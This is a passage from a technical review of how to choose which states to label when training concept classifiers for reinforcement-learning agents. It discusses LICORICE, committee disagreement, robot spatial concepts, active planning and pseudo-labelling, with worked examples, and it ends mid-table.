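The alternative is to query one concept in one state. The pool then contains pairs (s, k), where k indexes the concept, and the acquisition function scores each pair separately. A budget of 300 concept values can fully label 25 DoorKey states or provide single labels in as many as 300 different states. If the committee already predicts the agent's direction perfectly, single-concept queries need no more labels for direction, and most of the budget can go to labels about the door. Training needs one small change, which is to sum the concept loss only over the labeled concepts.

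Whether this saves effort depends on what the annotator spends time on. Suppose it takes four seconds to take in a picture and half a second to judge each concept. Labelling all twelve concepts in a DoorKey state then takes ten seconds. Labelling one concept in each of twelve different pictures takes 54 seconds, so those labels would have to be more than five times as informative to justify the extra time. Pair-level queries make more sense when the judgements themselves are slow, or when different concepts need different experts. A compromise is to choose a state and then ask only about its uncertain concepts.

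In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) apply this more selective approach to image classifiers. They fit each concept with a Gaussian process, a model whose predictive variance grows with distance from the labelled examples. They use this variance to decide which concepts to annotate, but not which images, and report that this makes active learning more effective.

### Concept queries for a reward model

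*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) tests pair-level queries more fully, using a reward model rather than a policy. The reward model scores answers written by language models, and later training can use those scores to push a language model towards the answers people prefer. Because the reward model takes no actions and visits no states, its pool of possible queries is fixed from the start.

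For a prompt x and an answer y, the model predicts a vector of concept scores c(x, y), such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and a vector of weights w(x) that depends on the prompt. The reward is their weighted sum, and a standard formula turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$r(x,y)=w(x)\cdot c(x,y),\qquad P(y\succ y')=\sigma\left(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\right)$$

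A query names one comparison between two answers and one concept, and asks which answer is better in that respect. The model predicts a mean and a variance σ² for each concept score, which supply the acquisition functions. Laguna and colleagues compared four:

- random choice among all pairs of comparison and concept;
- concept variance, the sum of the predicted variances of that concept for the two answers;
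- a concept-weighted influence score, which measures how far the difference in reward moves when the concept is set to a fixed value, plus 0.1 times the concept variance;
- expected information gain. (The printed formula has its two terms in reverse order, which would make every score negative, presumably by mistake.)

The data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of 63,967 prompts, each with four answers from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4o judged the answers on ten concepts, and the researchers computed the preference labels as a weighted sum of those judgements. Each round collected 320 concept labels, enough to label 32 comparisons on all ten concepts.

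Over five training runs per method, information gain raised concept accuracy fastest. The influence score came second, and concept variance did little better than random choice. Laguna and colleagues show this as learning curves and don't state how many labels the best method saved. Preference accuracy was about the same for all four methods, so choosing labels better improved the concepts but not the final prediction. The poor result for variance fits the example of the two frames above. Predicted variance can be high because a comparison is hard to judge, and collecting more labels doesn't make it easier.

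The gain also depended on the text representation. All the main results use vectors from Llama 2, a language model released before UltraFeedback. With vectors from a newer model that had probably seen the dataset in training, the concepts were already easy to predict, and extra labels helped little or not at all with any of the four methods. For an agent, this suggests comparing a random starting set with a slightly larger one before building an active learning system, because if the larger set does no better, choosing labels more carefully is unlikely to help.

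### Buying concept values at decision time

The influence score adapts a method from *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), which solves a different problem. All the labels discussed so far go into training, where each one permanently improves the classifier. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* instead requests true concept values when a finished model has to make a prediction. The system adds a concept's entropy to the expected effect of its value on the final prediction, subtracts the cost of asking, and requests the concept with the highest total. On bird photographs and medical X-rays, five such answers improved the result by 5 to 10 per cent according to the abstract and 20 to 25 per cent according to the results section, with dataset labels standing in for a human collaborator. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) also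 acquires concepts one at a time at decision time, but it uses the model's own predictions as the values, so no annotator is involved. It aims to produce a short explanation with few errors. On five sets of medical images, the share of correct diagnoses that relied on at least one wrongly predicted concept fell from 27.1 per cent with the strongest earlier method to 9.6 per cent. Neither method reduces the number of labels needed for training. Asking a human at decision time would also require many answers for an agent, because an episode can contain hundreds of decisions and each would need its own answers.

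### Nine spatial concepts for a robot arm

The most detailed study in a setting close to an agent's is *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021). A robot arm has to learn a concept such as "near" well enough to move a mug near a can. At run time it receives only point clouds, which are sets of points that a depth camera measures on visible surfaces. A classifier that works on point clouds needs thousands of labelled examples. During training, however, a simulator provides each object's exact position, orientation and size, and a concept is much easier to learn from those few numbers.

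Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping has two stages. A small network first learns from human answers to predict the concept from the simulator's numbers. It then labels 80,000 randomly generated scenes, and a larger network learns the concept from the point clouds of those scenes. The scene labels are pseudo-labels, assigned by a model rather than an annotator, so the larger network will also learn any mistake that the small one makes consistently.

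Each scene contains a fixed object, the anchor, and a second object that can move. The nine concepts are:

- *above*, defined by the angle between the vertical and the line joining the objects;
- a second version of *above*, defined by how far the objects' outlines overlap when seen from overhead;
- *near*, which applies within 0.3 metres;
- *upright*, for the moving object alone;
- *aligned horizontally* and *aligned vertically*, which compare the objects' axes;
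- *forward* and *front*, which both depend on the angle between the anchor's front and the direction of the moving object, with *front* limited to 45 degrees;
- *top*, for an object on the anchor's upper side, wherever that side points.

The last six depend on an object's orientation. To judge whether a bowl is upright, for example, the network has to recognise the bowl's opening from a partial view.

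#### Three kinds of question

In a label query, the system builds a scene and the person answers 1 or 0. The simulator can create any scene, so the system doesn't have to choose from a pool. Bobu and colleagues compared three ways to build one. A random query places the objects arbitrarily. A boundary query, which they call "confusion", searches for a scene for which the current network outputs 0.5. An "augment" query slightly changes a scene that the person has already labelled positive, or one labelled negative if negatives are rarer.

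In a demonstration query, the person arranges the scene and labels it. This lets people supply as many positive examples as they like, but arranging objects takes time. An expert took 2 minutes to label 100 scenes and 10 minutes to give 100 demonstrations.

A feature query asks about the concept itself. The three questions were whether the concept concerns a single object, whether it depends on the objects' absolute or relative position, and whether size matters. Each answer removes some of the network's inputs. If size doesn't matter for "upright", for example, the network no longer receives the objects' dimensions, so it cannot learn an accidental connection between them and the concept.

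#### Active choice helps when positives are rare

For seven of the nine concepts, random scenes included on average 8 positives for every 100 negatives, so a first batch of 100 labels would include about seven positives. Demonstrations, which had equal numbers of positives and negatives, gave much better classifiers than random labels for these concepts. They had no such advantage for "near" and "forward", where random scenes already include plenty of positives.

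Active label queries followed the same pattern, helping considerably for the seven concepts with rare positives and hardly at all for the other two. Augment queries improved most results, especially with few labels, because they turn one positive example into several. No single method of building the remaining scenes was best for every concept, but a random mixture of boundary and random queries was the most consistent. Feature queries sped up learning for all nine concepts but required three extra answers each.

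With feature queries, augment queries or this mixture, the final point-cloud classifiers in most cases reached at least 80 per cent accuracy after 500 labels, which take an expert about ten minutes. Demonstrations needed only 200 queries to reach that accuracy, but at the measured speeds those take 20 minutes, so budgeting annotation by query count alone would favour the slower method.

Classifiers trained directly on the labelled point clouds, without the first stage, reached about 70 per cent accuracy on the two versions of "above" and on "near". On the other six concepts they did no better than chance, even with the same actively chosen labels, so choosing labels actively did not make up for the lack of the 80,000 pseudo-labels. Bobu and colleagues also used each concept as a goal. Starting from 1,000 scenes without the concept, they searched for a position of the moving object that the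 classifier rated highly, then checked it against the concept's true definition. The two-stage method produced a correct position more than half the time, while some of the directly trained classifiers did so barely more than 10 per cent of the time.

The 80 per cent figure comes from a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative scenes, and the classifier's positive labels would be less reliable where positive scenes are rarer. Suppose it is right in 80 per cent of both kinds, and only 8 scenes are positive for every 100 negative ones. It then finds 6.4 of the 8 positives but also marks 20 of the 100 negatives as positive, so only about a quarter of the scenes it marks have the concept. This may be acceptable for a robot that searches for the highest-rated position, but not for someone who wants to read the concept off an agent's latent.

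Bobu and colleagues simulated the human answers with a program that had access to the true definitions, and the main results come from a single random seed. To imitate mistakes, they flipped some labels at random. Flipping 1 to 10 per cent did limited damage, while flipping 25 per cent made the concepts much worse. They point out that people's mistakes may not be random. A person who is unsure where "near" ends will make most errors close to the boundary, where boundary queries are concentrated. On a real robot arm, the classifiers found good positions for objects that had not appeared in training, though the paper reports no success rate for those trials.

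### Where active choice goes wrong

Rare concepts benefit most from active choice, but they also make it hard to start. The rarest concept in the Montezuma's Revenge study by Sreedharan and colleagues was present in 0.05 per cent of states, so a random starting set of 100 states has a 95 per cent chance of containing no example of it. If it contains none, every member of a committee trained on those labels will predict "absent" everywhere, the variation ratio will be 0 across the pool, and the acquisition function will be unable to rank the states. *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* (2021) reports a milder form of this cold start problem on images of digits and everyday objects, where selection by information gain degrades if the model starts without useful prior knowledge. The direct solution is to have a person find or arrange a few positive examples before the first round.

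The same paper finds that redundant queries also make selection worse. The loop above scores each state separately, so if one frame gets a high score, its neighbours in the same episode will too. A batch of ten may then be ten frames from one episode, with the annotator answering essentially the same question ten times. Smaller batches reduce the problem but require more retraining. It is simpler to allow only one state per episode in each batch, or to drop any candidate whose latent is very close to one already chosen.

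Outliers also attract queries. A pool of game frames may include a few corrupted images, or the flash that follows the character's death. The committee members were trained on nothing similar and disagree about these frames, which therefore get high scores round after round. The labels may be correct but useless for learning about ordinary play. An experimenter can guard against this by checking the first few batches and by multiplying each score by a measure of how many similar states the pool contains. However, this weighting also lowers the scores of states that show rare concepts, such as a door that has just opened. Removing known junk frames from the pool is safer than penalising everything uncommon.

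Disagreement also doesn't help when every member of the committee has learned the same wrong rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that when models reach correct answers through wrong concepts, their uncertainty about the concepts is often uninformative.

A less visible problem is that testing a classifier on actively chosen states gives a biased estimate of its accuracy. Active choice deliberately favours hard states, so accuracy on those states underestimates accuracy in general. Suppose a tenth of the pool is hard, and the classifier is wrong in 40 per cent of hard states and 2 per cent of easy ones. Its true error is 5.8 per cent, but if half of the actively chosen states are hard, its error on them is 21 per cent. Testing on chosen states can also overestimate accuracy, for instance when many of them are slight variations of training examples.

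Ye and colleagues split each batch of actively chosen states into a training part and a validation part, and use the validation part to decide when to stop training. This is reasonable for stopping, since it only compares versions of one classifier on the same states, but the resulting score doesn't estimate concept error on the states an agent normally visits. Weighting the states afterwards doesn't fix this, because statisticians correct for uneven sampling by dividing by each item's chance of selection, and a rule that always takes the top ten gives most of the pool zero chance. The first step of the loop therefore sets aside a random test set, even though this uses 30 of the 130 labels.

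The training set has a similar bias, which shifts the classifier's probabilities. If the door is open in 10 per cent of states but in half of the labelled ones, logistic regression will predict "open" too often. If states were selected only by their label, as with balanced demonstrations, subtracting log 9 (about 2.2) from the constant b corrects the shift. No such simple correction exists for states chosen by an acquisition function.

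### Letting people pick the examples

A person who can see many states at once may choose better than any of these formulas. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that cuts images into patches, records a network's latent for each, and displays similar patches close together. The user picks positive and negative examples of a concept, a small classifier trains on them in under a minute, and the display then shows the classifier's confidence for every patch. Users can look for patches that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, which an acquisition function based on uncertainty would never select.

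Zhao and colleagues tested this on road scenes, with a network that detects lost cargo, for the concepts "standard objects" and "bobby cars" (toy cars that children ride). The comparison method queried the patches the classifier was least certain about and received 44 labels over four rounds. Classifiers trained on examples that people had picked did better for both concepts, even with only 16 labels.

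The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of picking, because users could also crop a patch to the part that showed the concept, and the comparison method had no such help. The score was precision among the classifier's top-ranked patches, so it is a poor measure of how many positives the classifier missed. Still, the result agrees with the demonstrations in Bobu and colleagues' study, where people also did well by supplying positives that random sampling seldom finds. For an agent, the equivalent would be to show a user a screen of frames from many episodes, arranged by latent, and have them pick a dozen in which the door is open.

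Zhao and colleagues also found a limit that no choice of labels could remove. For "bobby cars", even a classifier trained on every available patch had precision below 0.5 beyond its top 50 results. The cargo network had learned only to separate cargo, road and background, and its latents hardly distinguished one kind of cargo from another. Switching to latents from a general image classifier raised precision in the top 50 from about 0.4 to 0.7 for "bobby cars" and from about 0.5 to 0.9 for "dogs".

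## Asking for labels while the agent is still learning

In the previous section's DoorKey example, the pool of 10,000 states came from an agent that had finished training. An agent with a concept bottleneck needs labels during training, because f can learn only from the concepts that g predicts. At that stage, the agent hasn't yet reached many of the states that will matter later, and its policy determines which states are available to label.

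### How the policy changes the pool

Let d^π(s) be the share of its time that an agent with policy π spends in state s. The error of a concept classifier g, given the true labels c, is then

$$E(g,\pi)=\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,[g(s)\neq c(s)]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. A better policy changes the weights d^π(s), so the error can rise although neither the classifier nor the labels have changed. For example, if an untrained DoorKey agent sees an open door in 1 per cent of its states, a classifier that always outputs "closed" has an error of 0.01. Once the agent has learned to open the door and spends half its time with the door open, the same classifier has an error of 0.5.

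The change in error can't exceed the total variation distance between the two policies' states:

$$|E(g,\pi')-E(g,\pi)|\le\frac12\sum_s|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)|$$

A low error on early states therefore still suggests a low error after a small policy update, but it guarantees little once the agent mostly visits different states.

With a bottleneck, f also depends on g. If g keeps classifying an open door as closed, f may never learn to send the agent through it. The agent then seldom reaches the far side, so few states from there are available to label.

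Ranking states by disagreement can make this mismatch worse, because a committee may disagree most about states that the policy no longer visits. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where the labels are a person's comparisons between two short stretches of behaviour, and a reward model learns from them. In their example task, an agent moves across a 10 by 10 square towards a goal. Queries drawn from all stored experience, whether at random or by disagreement, were mostly about places outside the current policy's range. Querying only recent behaviour led to much faster learning. In simulated locomotion tasks, drawing 20 or 50 per cent of the queries from all stored experience made performance worse.

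The advice to query recent behaviour probably applies to concept labels too. But a reward model used for training mainly has to be accurate for behaviour close to the current policy's, while someone who uses a "door open" classifier to find out why an agent failed also needs it to be accurate in unusual states, which recent behaviour may not include.

### LICORICE step by step

LICORICE, the method of Ye and colleagues, alternates between requesting labels and training the policy. Its parameters are a total budget of B labelled states, a number of iterations M, an acceptance probability p, a pool ratio τ and a committee size N. The steps below use the DoorKey budget of B = 300. The other values, M = 3, p = 0.1, τ = 10 and N = 5, are chosen for illustration.

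1. Divide the budget equally, so that each iteration can buy B/M = 100 labelled states.
2. Run the current policy and accept each state it visits into a candidate pool with probability p. Stop when the pool holds τ × 100 = 1,000 states, which takes about 10,000 steps.
3. Train a committee of N concept models on all the labels so far, and score every candidate by how much the members disagree.
4. Buy labels for all 12 concepts in a batch of the highest-scoring states, and divide the batch between a training set and a validation set. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the iteration's 100 labels are gone.
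5. Train the concept network g on the labels from this and all earlier iterations, using the validation set to decide when to stop.
6. Freeze g and train f with PPO on the concepts that g predicts.
7. Return to step 2 with the new policy. In the next iteration, f starts again, but with a penalty for departing from the previous policy.

Most of the saving in labels comes from step 6. CPM needs a label for every state that PPO uses, because g and f learn together. In LICORICE, g doesn't change while f learns, so PPO can run for millions of steps without labels. Freezing g also prevents the reward from pushing additional information into the concept outputs. But any mistake in g remains until the next iteration, and f has to learn to compensate for it.

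Accepting each state into the pool with only probability p reduces the number of near-identical frames. If the correlation between the values of "door open" in two states k steps apart is 0.95^k, then 100 consecutive states are only as useful as about 3 independent ones for estimating how often the door is open. With p = 0.1, accepted states are ten steps apart on average, and 100 of them are as useful as about 21 independent ones. Collecting them takes ten times as many environment steps, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a real robot.

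The pool ratio τ determines how selective the committee can be. With τ = 1, the pool holds exactly as many states as can be labelled in that iteration, so ranking them makes no difference. A larger τ allows more selection, but the states take longer to collect and the highest-scoring ones are more likely to be outliers. Debole and colleagues use a similar random pool for image classification, partly to avoid labelling uncertain images that closely resemble each other. In a collection of face photographs with 39 concepts per image, fully labelling 60 random images takes 2,340 labels. Their active method instead draws 95 images at random and uses the same number of labels on the most uncertain of their 3,705 concept values.

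LICORICE keeps old labels (step 5), whereas Laguna and colleagues discard the oldest annotations for their reward model once a buffer is full. Keeping old labels makes sense for concepts such as "door open", because a state's label remains correct even when the policy changes. But old states can outnumber recent ones in the training set, and g may then fit the early states better than the ones the agent now visits.

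Restarting f in step 7 addresses a problem that arises when g improves. Suppose the first g often outputs "closed" for an open door when the agent stands next to it. The first f may learn to walk forward when g outputs "closed". Once a better g reports the door correctly, that habit makes the agent walk into closed doors. A new f has no such habit, but on its own it would have to relearn the whole task from scratch. LICORICE therefore adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, which is zero when they give the same action probabilities and grows as they differ. The new f can then copy useful behaviour from the old policy while learning to produce it from better concepts. The penalty uses only the old policy's action probabilities, so it requires no labels.

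With only one iteration (M = 1), every label comes from states that an untrained policy visits. Increasing M lets later labels come from states that more capable policies visit, but each early iteration then has few labels and trains f on a poor g. More iterations also take more computation. If step 4 requests labels for 20 states at a time, the example above trains 75 committee members (5 rounds with 5 members in each of 3 iterations) and runs PPO three times.

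### What 300 labelled states bought

Ye and colleagues fixed a budget for each environment and ran every method with five random seeds. The last column compares each budget with the number of states that CPM labelled.

| Environment | States labelled | Single concept values | CPM states per LICORICE state |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 3,600 | about 13,300 |
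| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 3,300 | about 3,300 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 24,000 | 5,000 |
| Pong | 5,000 | 35,000 | 2,000 |

One table caption in the LICORICE paper gives Boxing's budget as 300. The main text and a separate experiment with varying budgets both give 3,000, so the caption is probably a misprint.

At ten seconds per state, a person could label the DoorKey states in 50 minutes and the Pong states in about 14 hours. Programs supplied the labels, as in the CPM runs, except in separate tests where the vision-language model GPT-4o supplied them.

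The clearest comparison comes from DoorKey. Reward is a share of the maximum.

| Method | When and how it buys 300 labelled states | Reward | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LICORICE | Throughout training, choosing by disagreement | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Random-Q | At random points in training | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Disagreement-Q | At the start, choosing by disagreement | 0.76 | 0.39 |

Disagreement-Q chooses states more carefully than Random-Q but does worse on both measures, probably because it requests its labels too early. At the start, the DoorKey agent has hardly ever opened the door, so the pool contains few states with the door open. Random-Q requests some of its labels later, when the agent has begun to reach those states. The timing of label requests can therefore matter more than how the states are ranked.

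This result comes from one small environment, and the two baselines differ in both timing and ranking, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Timing can't explain all of LICORICE's advantage, because Random-Q spreads its labels over training and still has more than five times LICORICE's concept error. LICORICE also chooses its states by disagreement, thins out similar ones, and trains g separately from f, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

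Reward can also be high when concept error is high. If mistakes were independent and equally common in all 12 concepts, an error of 0.05 would leave 54 per cent of states with every concept right, and an error of 0.27 would leave only 2 per cent. Random-Q nevertheless earned 0.89 of the maximum reward, because f learns from whatever g outputs and can use a consistently wrong value just as well as a correct one. Ye and colleagues summarise LICORICE as saving labels without reducing performance, but high reward alone wouldn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

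### Removing parts of the method

Ye and colleagues also tested versions of LICORICE that each lacked one of its three main components: repeated iterations, active choice of states, and thinning of similar states. The result for DynamicObstacles, where the agent crosses a grid among moving obstacles, is the hardest to interpret. Without active choice, the reward was 0.58 ± 0.53.

The spread is nearly as large as the mean. If it is a standard deviation over five runs, three runs at 0.97 and two at 0 would produce exactly these figures. A 95 per cent interval for the mean would then run from about −0.1 to 1.2, which includes full reward. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much reward active choice adds on average. It does suggest that some training runs fail badly without active choice, which matters to anyone who can label only one run. A random draw may contain too few states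 with an obstacle right next to the agent, where a wrong concept does the most harm.

Using entropy instead of disagreement as the acquisition function made almost no difference, which is unsurprising when the image leaves few states ambiguous. With fully visible states, an experimenter could reasonably choose whichever score is easier to compute and put more effort into scheduling label requests.

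### Planning towards states worth asking about

LICORICE labels only states that the agent visits while pursuing reward. If an informative state brings no reward, the agent may never visit it. *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning* (Li and Silver, 2023) describes a simulated robot that chooses its actions to reach states worth asking about.

This robot is a planner, not an agent trained by reinforcement learning. It is given a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no concepts about particular objects, such as Covers(block, target), but has to learn what they mean. Each state lists numbers for every object, such as its position and width, so the classifiers connect predicates to these numbers and not to images or latents. The robot starts with 50 demonstrations per environment and two labelled examples of each predicate, one positive and one negative.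 It has to ask an expert for any other labels.

For every predicate, the robot trains a committee of ten small networks. In each state, it asks about every combination of predicate and objects for which the entropy of the committee's average prediction exceeds 0.05. This threshold is low enough that the robot asks unless the committee gives one answer a probability of about 99 per cent or more. There is no fixed budget of questions, and the robot asks fewer as the committee's predictions become more certain. The method therefore suits an expert who is always available better than one who has set aside an hour.

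Choosing questions well isn't enough if the interesting states never arise. In PickPlace1D, one of the three test environments, blocks never start on their targets. The hard cases for "covers" are blocks that lie partly over a target, and the robot sees one only if it picks up a block and puts it down in the right place. It finds such states by simulating many possible action sequences with the rules it has learned so far. Each sequence gets the score

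$$\text{score}=\sum_{t}\sum_{\psi}H(\psi,x_t)$$

where H(ψ, x_t) is the committee's entropy about the predicate ψ, applied to particular objects, in the simulated state x_t. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score and asks its questions along the way.

Li and Silver tested the method in three environments:

- PickPlace1D, with two blocks, two targets and three predicates, where the robot has to cover each target with a block;
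- Two Rooms, with nine predicates, where it builds a tower in one room and turns a dial in another to switch a light on or off;
- Blocks, with five predicates, where it explores with three or four blocks and then has to build towers from five or six.

The experiment used ten random seeds, and each run lasted 1,000 actions. After every episode, the robot attempted 50 new tasks. Three of the six baselines changed how the robot acted. One planned towards randomly chosen symbolic goals (a method called GLIB), one acted at random, and one took no actions, so it could ask only about starting states. The other three changed what the robot asked about. One asked about everything, one about nothing, and one about random combinations.

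The full method needed far fewer actions to learn than random exploration did, and it soon solved more tasks than the robot that never moved. It beat GLIB in PickPlace1D and Blocks but matched it in Two Rooms, where useful states can be many actions away and random simulation seldom reaches them. A robot that asked about everything solved about as many tasks but needed far more answers. In PickPlace1D, after 50 episodes of three actions each, the full method solved nearly every task and asked almost exclusively about partly covered targets.

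#### How many questions the robot asked

Li and Silver show total query counts only as curves, but their scale can be estimated from the set-up. A PickPlace1D state allows seven questions: four about covering, two about holding a block, and one about whether the hand is empty. Asking all seven after each of 1,000 actions would take about 7,000 answers. The random baseline asked each possible question with a probability of 0.03, a rate chosen to roughly match the full method's. This suggests about 200 answers in PickPlace1D. Each answer is a single concept value, whereas LICORICE's 300 labelled DoorKey states contain 3,600 such values. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, partly because the robot reads object positions from the simulator, while the DoorKey agent must extract them from an image.

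The robot asked mostly about difficult predicates. In PickPlace1D, 84.4 per cent of its questions were about "covers", 10.1 per cent about "holding" and 5.5 per cent about "hand empty". This is partly because there are more pairs of blocks and targets to ask about, but per possible question the robot still asked about "covers" roughly four times as often as about either of the others. In Two Rooms the difference per possible question was smaller. There, 44.8 per cent of the questions were about "on", which relates the positions of two blocks, but three blocks form six ordered pairs, so each pair received about 7.5 per cent. The robot has only one gripper, and 5.3 per cent of the questions were about whether it was open. LICORICE can't skip easier concepts in this way because it always labels every concept in a state.

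Performance fell sharply in all three environments when a single network replaced the committee. When 5 per cent of the expert's answers in PickPlace1D were wrong, the robot asked many more questions and solved fewer tasks.

The planning step also depends on a simulator that predicts the result of each action exactly, and few real robots have one. Adding random errors to the positions of placed blocks noticeably reduced the number of tasks solved. The robot retrained all its models after every episode, so a run typically took 3 to 36 hours.

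### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on predicates for planning tends to replace the expert with a large pretrained model. In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025), a language model proposes predicates and suggests how actions are likely to change them. Pseudo-labels derived from these proposals are used to train classifiers on demonstrations. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro writes candidate predicates, and the system keeps the set that best helps a planner find plans similar to successful demonstrations. These methods save the expert's time, but a predicate that helps with planning may differ from what a person means by its name.

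*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines automatic labels with a reward for exploration in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each concept is a mask marking an object's pixels, such as those of a microwave door's handle. GPT-4 picks the object from a description of the task, and an image model produces the masks. The agent's network learns to reconstruct each mask from a latent, and the agent gets a larger extra reward when the reconstruction error is larger. The agent therefore seeks out views of the object that it can't yet represent well, much as Li and Silver's robot seeks out states where its committee's predictions are uncertain.

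With the image model's masks, this method had a higher success rate than every baseline on four of five simulated manipulation tasks. A real robot arm trained this way succeeded 80 per cent of the time on one task. However, the method requires a mask at every training step, which increased the running time from about four hours to eight. It removes the human annotator without reducing the number of labels, so it doesn't answer the question that LICORICE addresses. Success rates also don't measure how accurately the agent's latents represent the object.

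The closest relative of LICORICE reduces the number of concepts instead of the number of states. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, two of whom also worked on LICORICE, start with a long list of yes-or-no concepts and select the k that matter most for the agent's decisions. They measure the difference between two states by

$$D_{s,s'}=\max_a|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)|$$

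where Q(s, a) is the total future reward that a trained agent expects after action a in state s. A selection is poor if it gives the same concept values to two states with a large D. In DoorKey, for example, two states may differ only in whether the door in front of the agent is open. Walking forward works in one and fails in the other, so dropping "door open" would confuse states that require different actions.

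Let ε be the largest D between any two states that the selected concepts fail to distinguish. The best policy using those concepts then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in expected reward, where γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 20,000ε. DoorKey's maximum reward is 1, so the bound has little practical use there, although ε still helps to rank selections.

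With a quarter of the available concepts and perfect knowledge of their values, this method earned the most reward in four of five environments. On a Minigrid task with 44 candidate concepts, it beat the best alternative by 28 per cent. An annotator would label only 11 concepts per state instead of 44. But selecting those 11 requires a trained agent and the values of all 44 candidates in a sample of states. If no program can supply those values, someone has to label all 44 concepts for that sample first.

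## Extending a few labels to many unlabelled states

A DoorKey agent that trains for four million steps visits four million states, and an annotator may label 300 of them. The concept classifiers described so far mostly learn from the labelled states and ignore the rest. Semi-supervised learning also uses the unlabelled states. It can copy labels from labelled states to similar ones, or learn from the unlabelled states how to split a state into separate factors, so that a few labels are enough to name the factors. Both methods replace some of the annotator's time with computation, as in Bobu and colleagues' study, where a small network labelled 80,000 scenes for a larger one.

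### When similar states share a concept value

Unlabelled states show which latents occur and which lie close together, but not what any of them means. Semi-supervised methods extend the few known labels to these states using the smoothness assumption, which holds that states close to each other tend to share a concept value. Two states can be close in latent space or in time.

For an agent, the assumption that nearby states share a label fails at events such as a door opening. In DoorKey, opening the door changes one square of the picture, while taking a step changes two, the one the agent leaves and the one it enters. Pixel distance therefore gives little sign that the opening matters more than the step. The agent's latents may better separate the frames before and after the door opens, because the best action changes, but reward training doesn't guarantee this.

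Closeness in time has the same weakness. Suppose an episode lasts 100 frames and the door opens after frame 60. Of the 99 pairs of consecutive frames, 98 share the same value of "door open", so assuming that consecutive frames share a label is nearly always right. But if an experimenter labels frame 30 and copies "closed" to the whole episode, 40 frames get the wrong value. Copying a label only to the ten frames on either side is safer. Averaged over all choices of the labelled frame, about 6 per cent of the copies are wrong. However, these errors all lie within ten frames of the opening, the frames that matter most to someone who wants to know why the agent did or didn't walk through the door.

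Knowledge of the environment can help extend labels to more states. In DoorKey, the door changes only when the agent uses its "toggle" action, so an experimenter can copy a label for the door's state to neighbouring time steps, stopping at every toggle. This doesn't work for changes that the agent doesn't cause, such as another robot closing the door.

### Pseudo-labels from the classifier itself

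The simplest source of pseudo-labels is the concept classifier itself. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025), a survey of methods that outline organs and tumours in scans, describes the usual loop:

1. Train the model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to assign pseudo-labels to the unlabelled data.
3. Retrain it on both sets together.
4. Update the pseudo-labels with the retrained model, and repeat until performance stops improving.

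In self-training, one model refines its own pseudo-labels, whereas in co-training, models that receive different views of the data supply pseudo-labels to each other. For the concept "door open", one model could receive the current picture and the other the agent's recent actions. Co-training helps only if the models make different mistakes.

Nothing in the self-training loop checks the pseudo-labels against the truth. If the first classifier outputs "closed" for open doors at the edge of the picture, the second trains on those mistakes and will probably repeat them with more confidence. *TraPO* (2025) describes a similar effect in language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems. Without true answers to determine the reward, the model eventually produces wrong answers confidently. Adding true answers for 10 per cent of the data brought performance close to that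 of full supervision.

A common safeguard is to keep only confident pseudo-labels. *SemiOccam* (2025), an image classification method, discards those below a confidence threshold and then takes the same number from each class. It also assigns pseudo-labels only once, so that fewer errors accumulate. Suppose 5,000 "closed" states and 200 "open" ones pass the threshold. Keeping half of the smaller group and an equal number from the larger one adds 100 of each, which prevents the common value from dominating the training data. However, as with balanced demonstrations, the classifier will predict "open" too often.

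The threshold also limits how much the classifier improves, because the pseudo-labels that pass it are mostly ones the classifier would have got right anyway. The states it rejects are unusual views and moments close to an event, where a label would help more. Active learning sends these states to the annotator, so the two methods combine well, with pseudo-labels for the high-confidence states and human labels for some of the others.

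### How one wrong label spreads

Pseudo-labels can also come from neighbouring states. In the nearest-neighbour method, an unlabelled state takes the label of the closest labelled state, or an average over the closest few. Graph propagation also uses the unlabelled states in between. It connects each state to its neighbours, holds the annotator's labels fixed, and repeatedly sets every other state's value to the weighted average of its neighbours' values:

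$$f_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}f_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here f is 1 for "open" and 0 for "closed", and w_ij is larger when states i and j are more alike. A label can therefore spread far through a chain of similar states, but not easily across a gap in the chain.

For example, suppose 12 states are evenly spaced along a line in the latent space, and each is connected to its neighbours with equal weight. The door is closed in states 1 to 9 and open in states 10 to 12. The annotator labels states 2, 5, 8 and 11. The table shows the values propagation converges to when all four labels are right, and when the annotator mistakenly labels state 5 "open".

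| State | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 | **5** | 6 | 7 | **8** | 9 | 10 | **11** | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All labels right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
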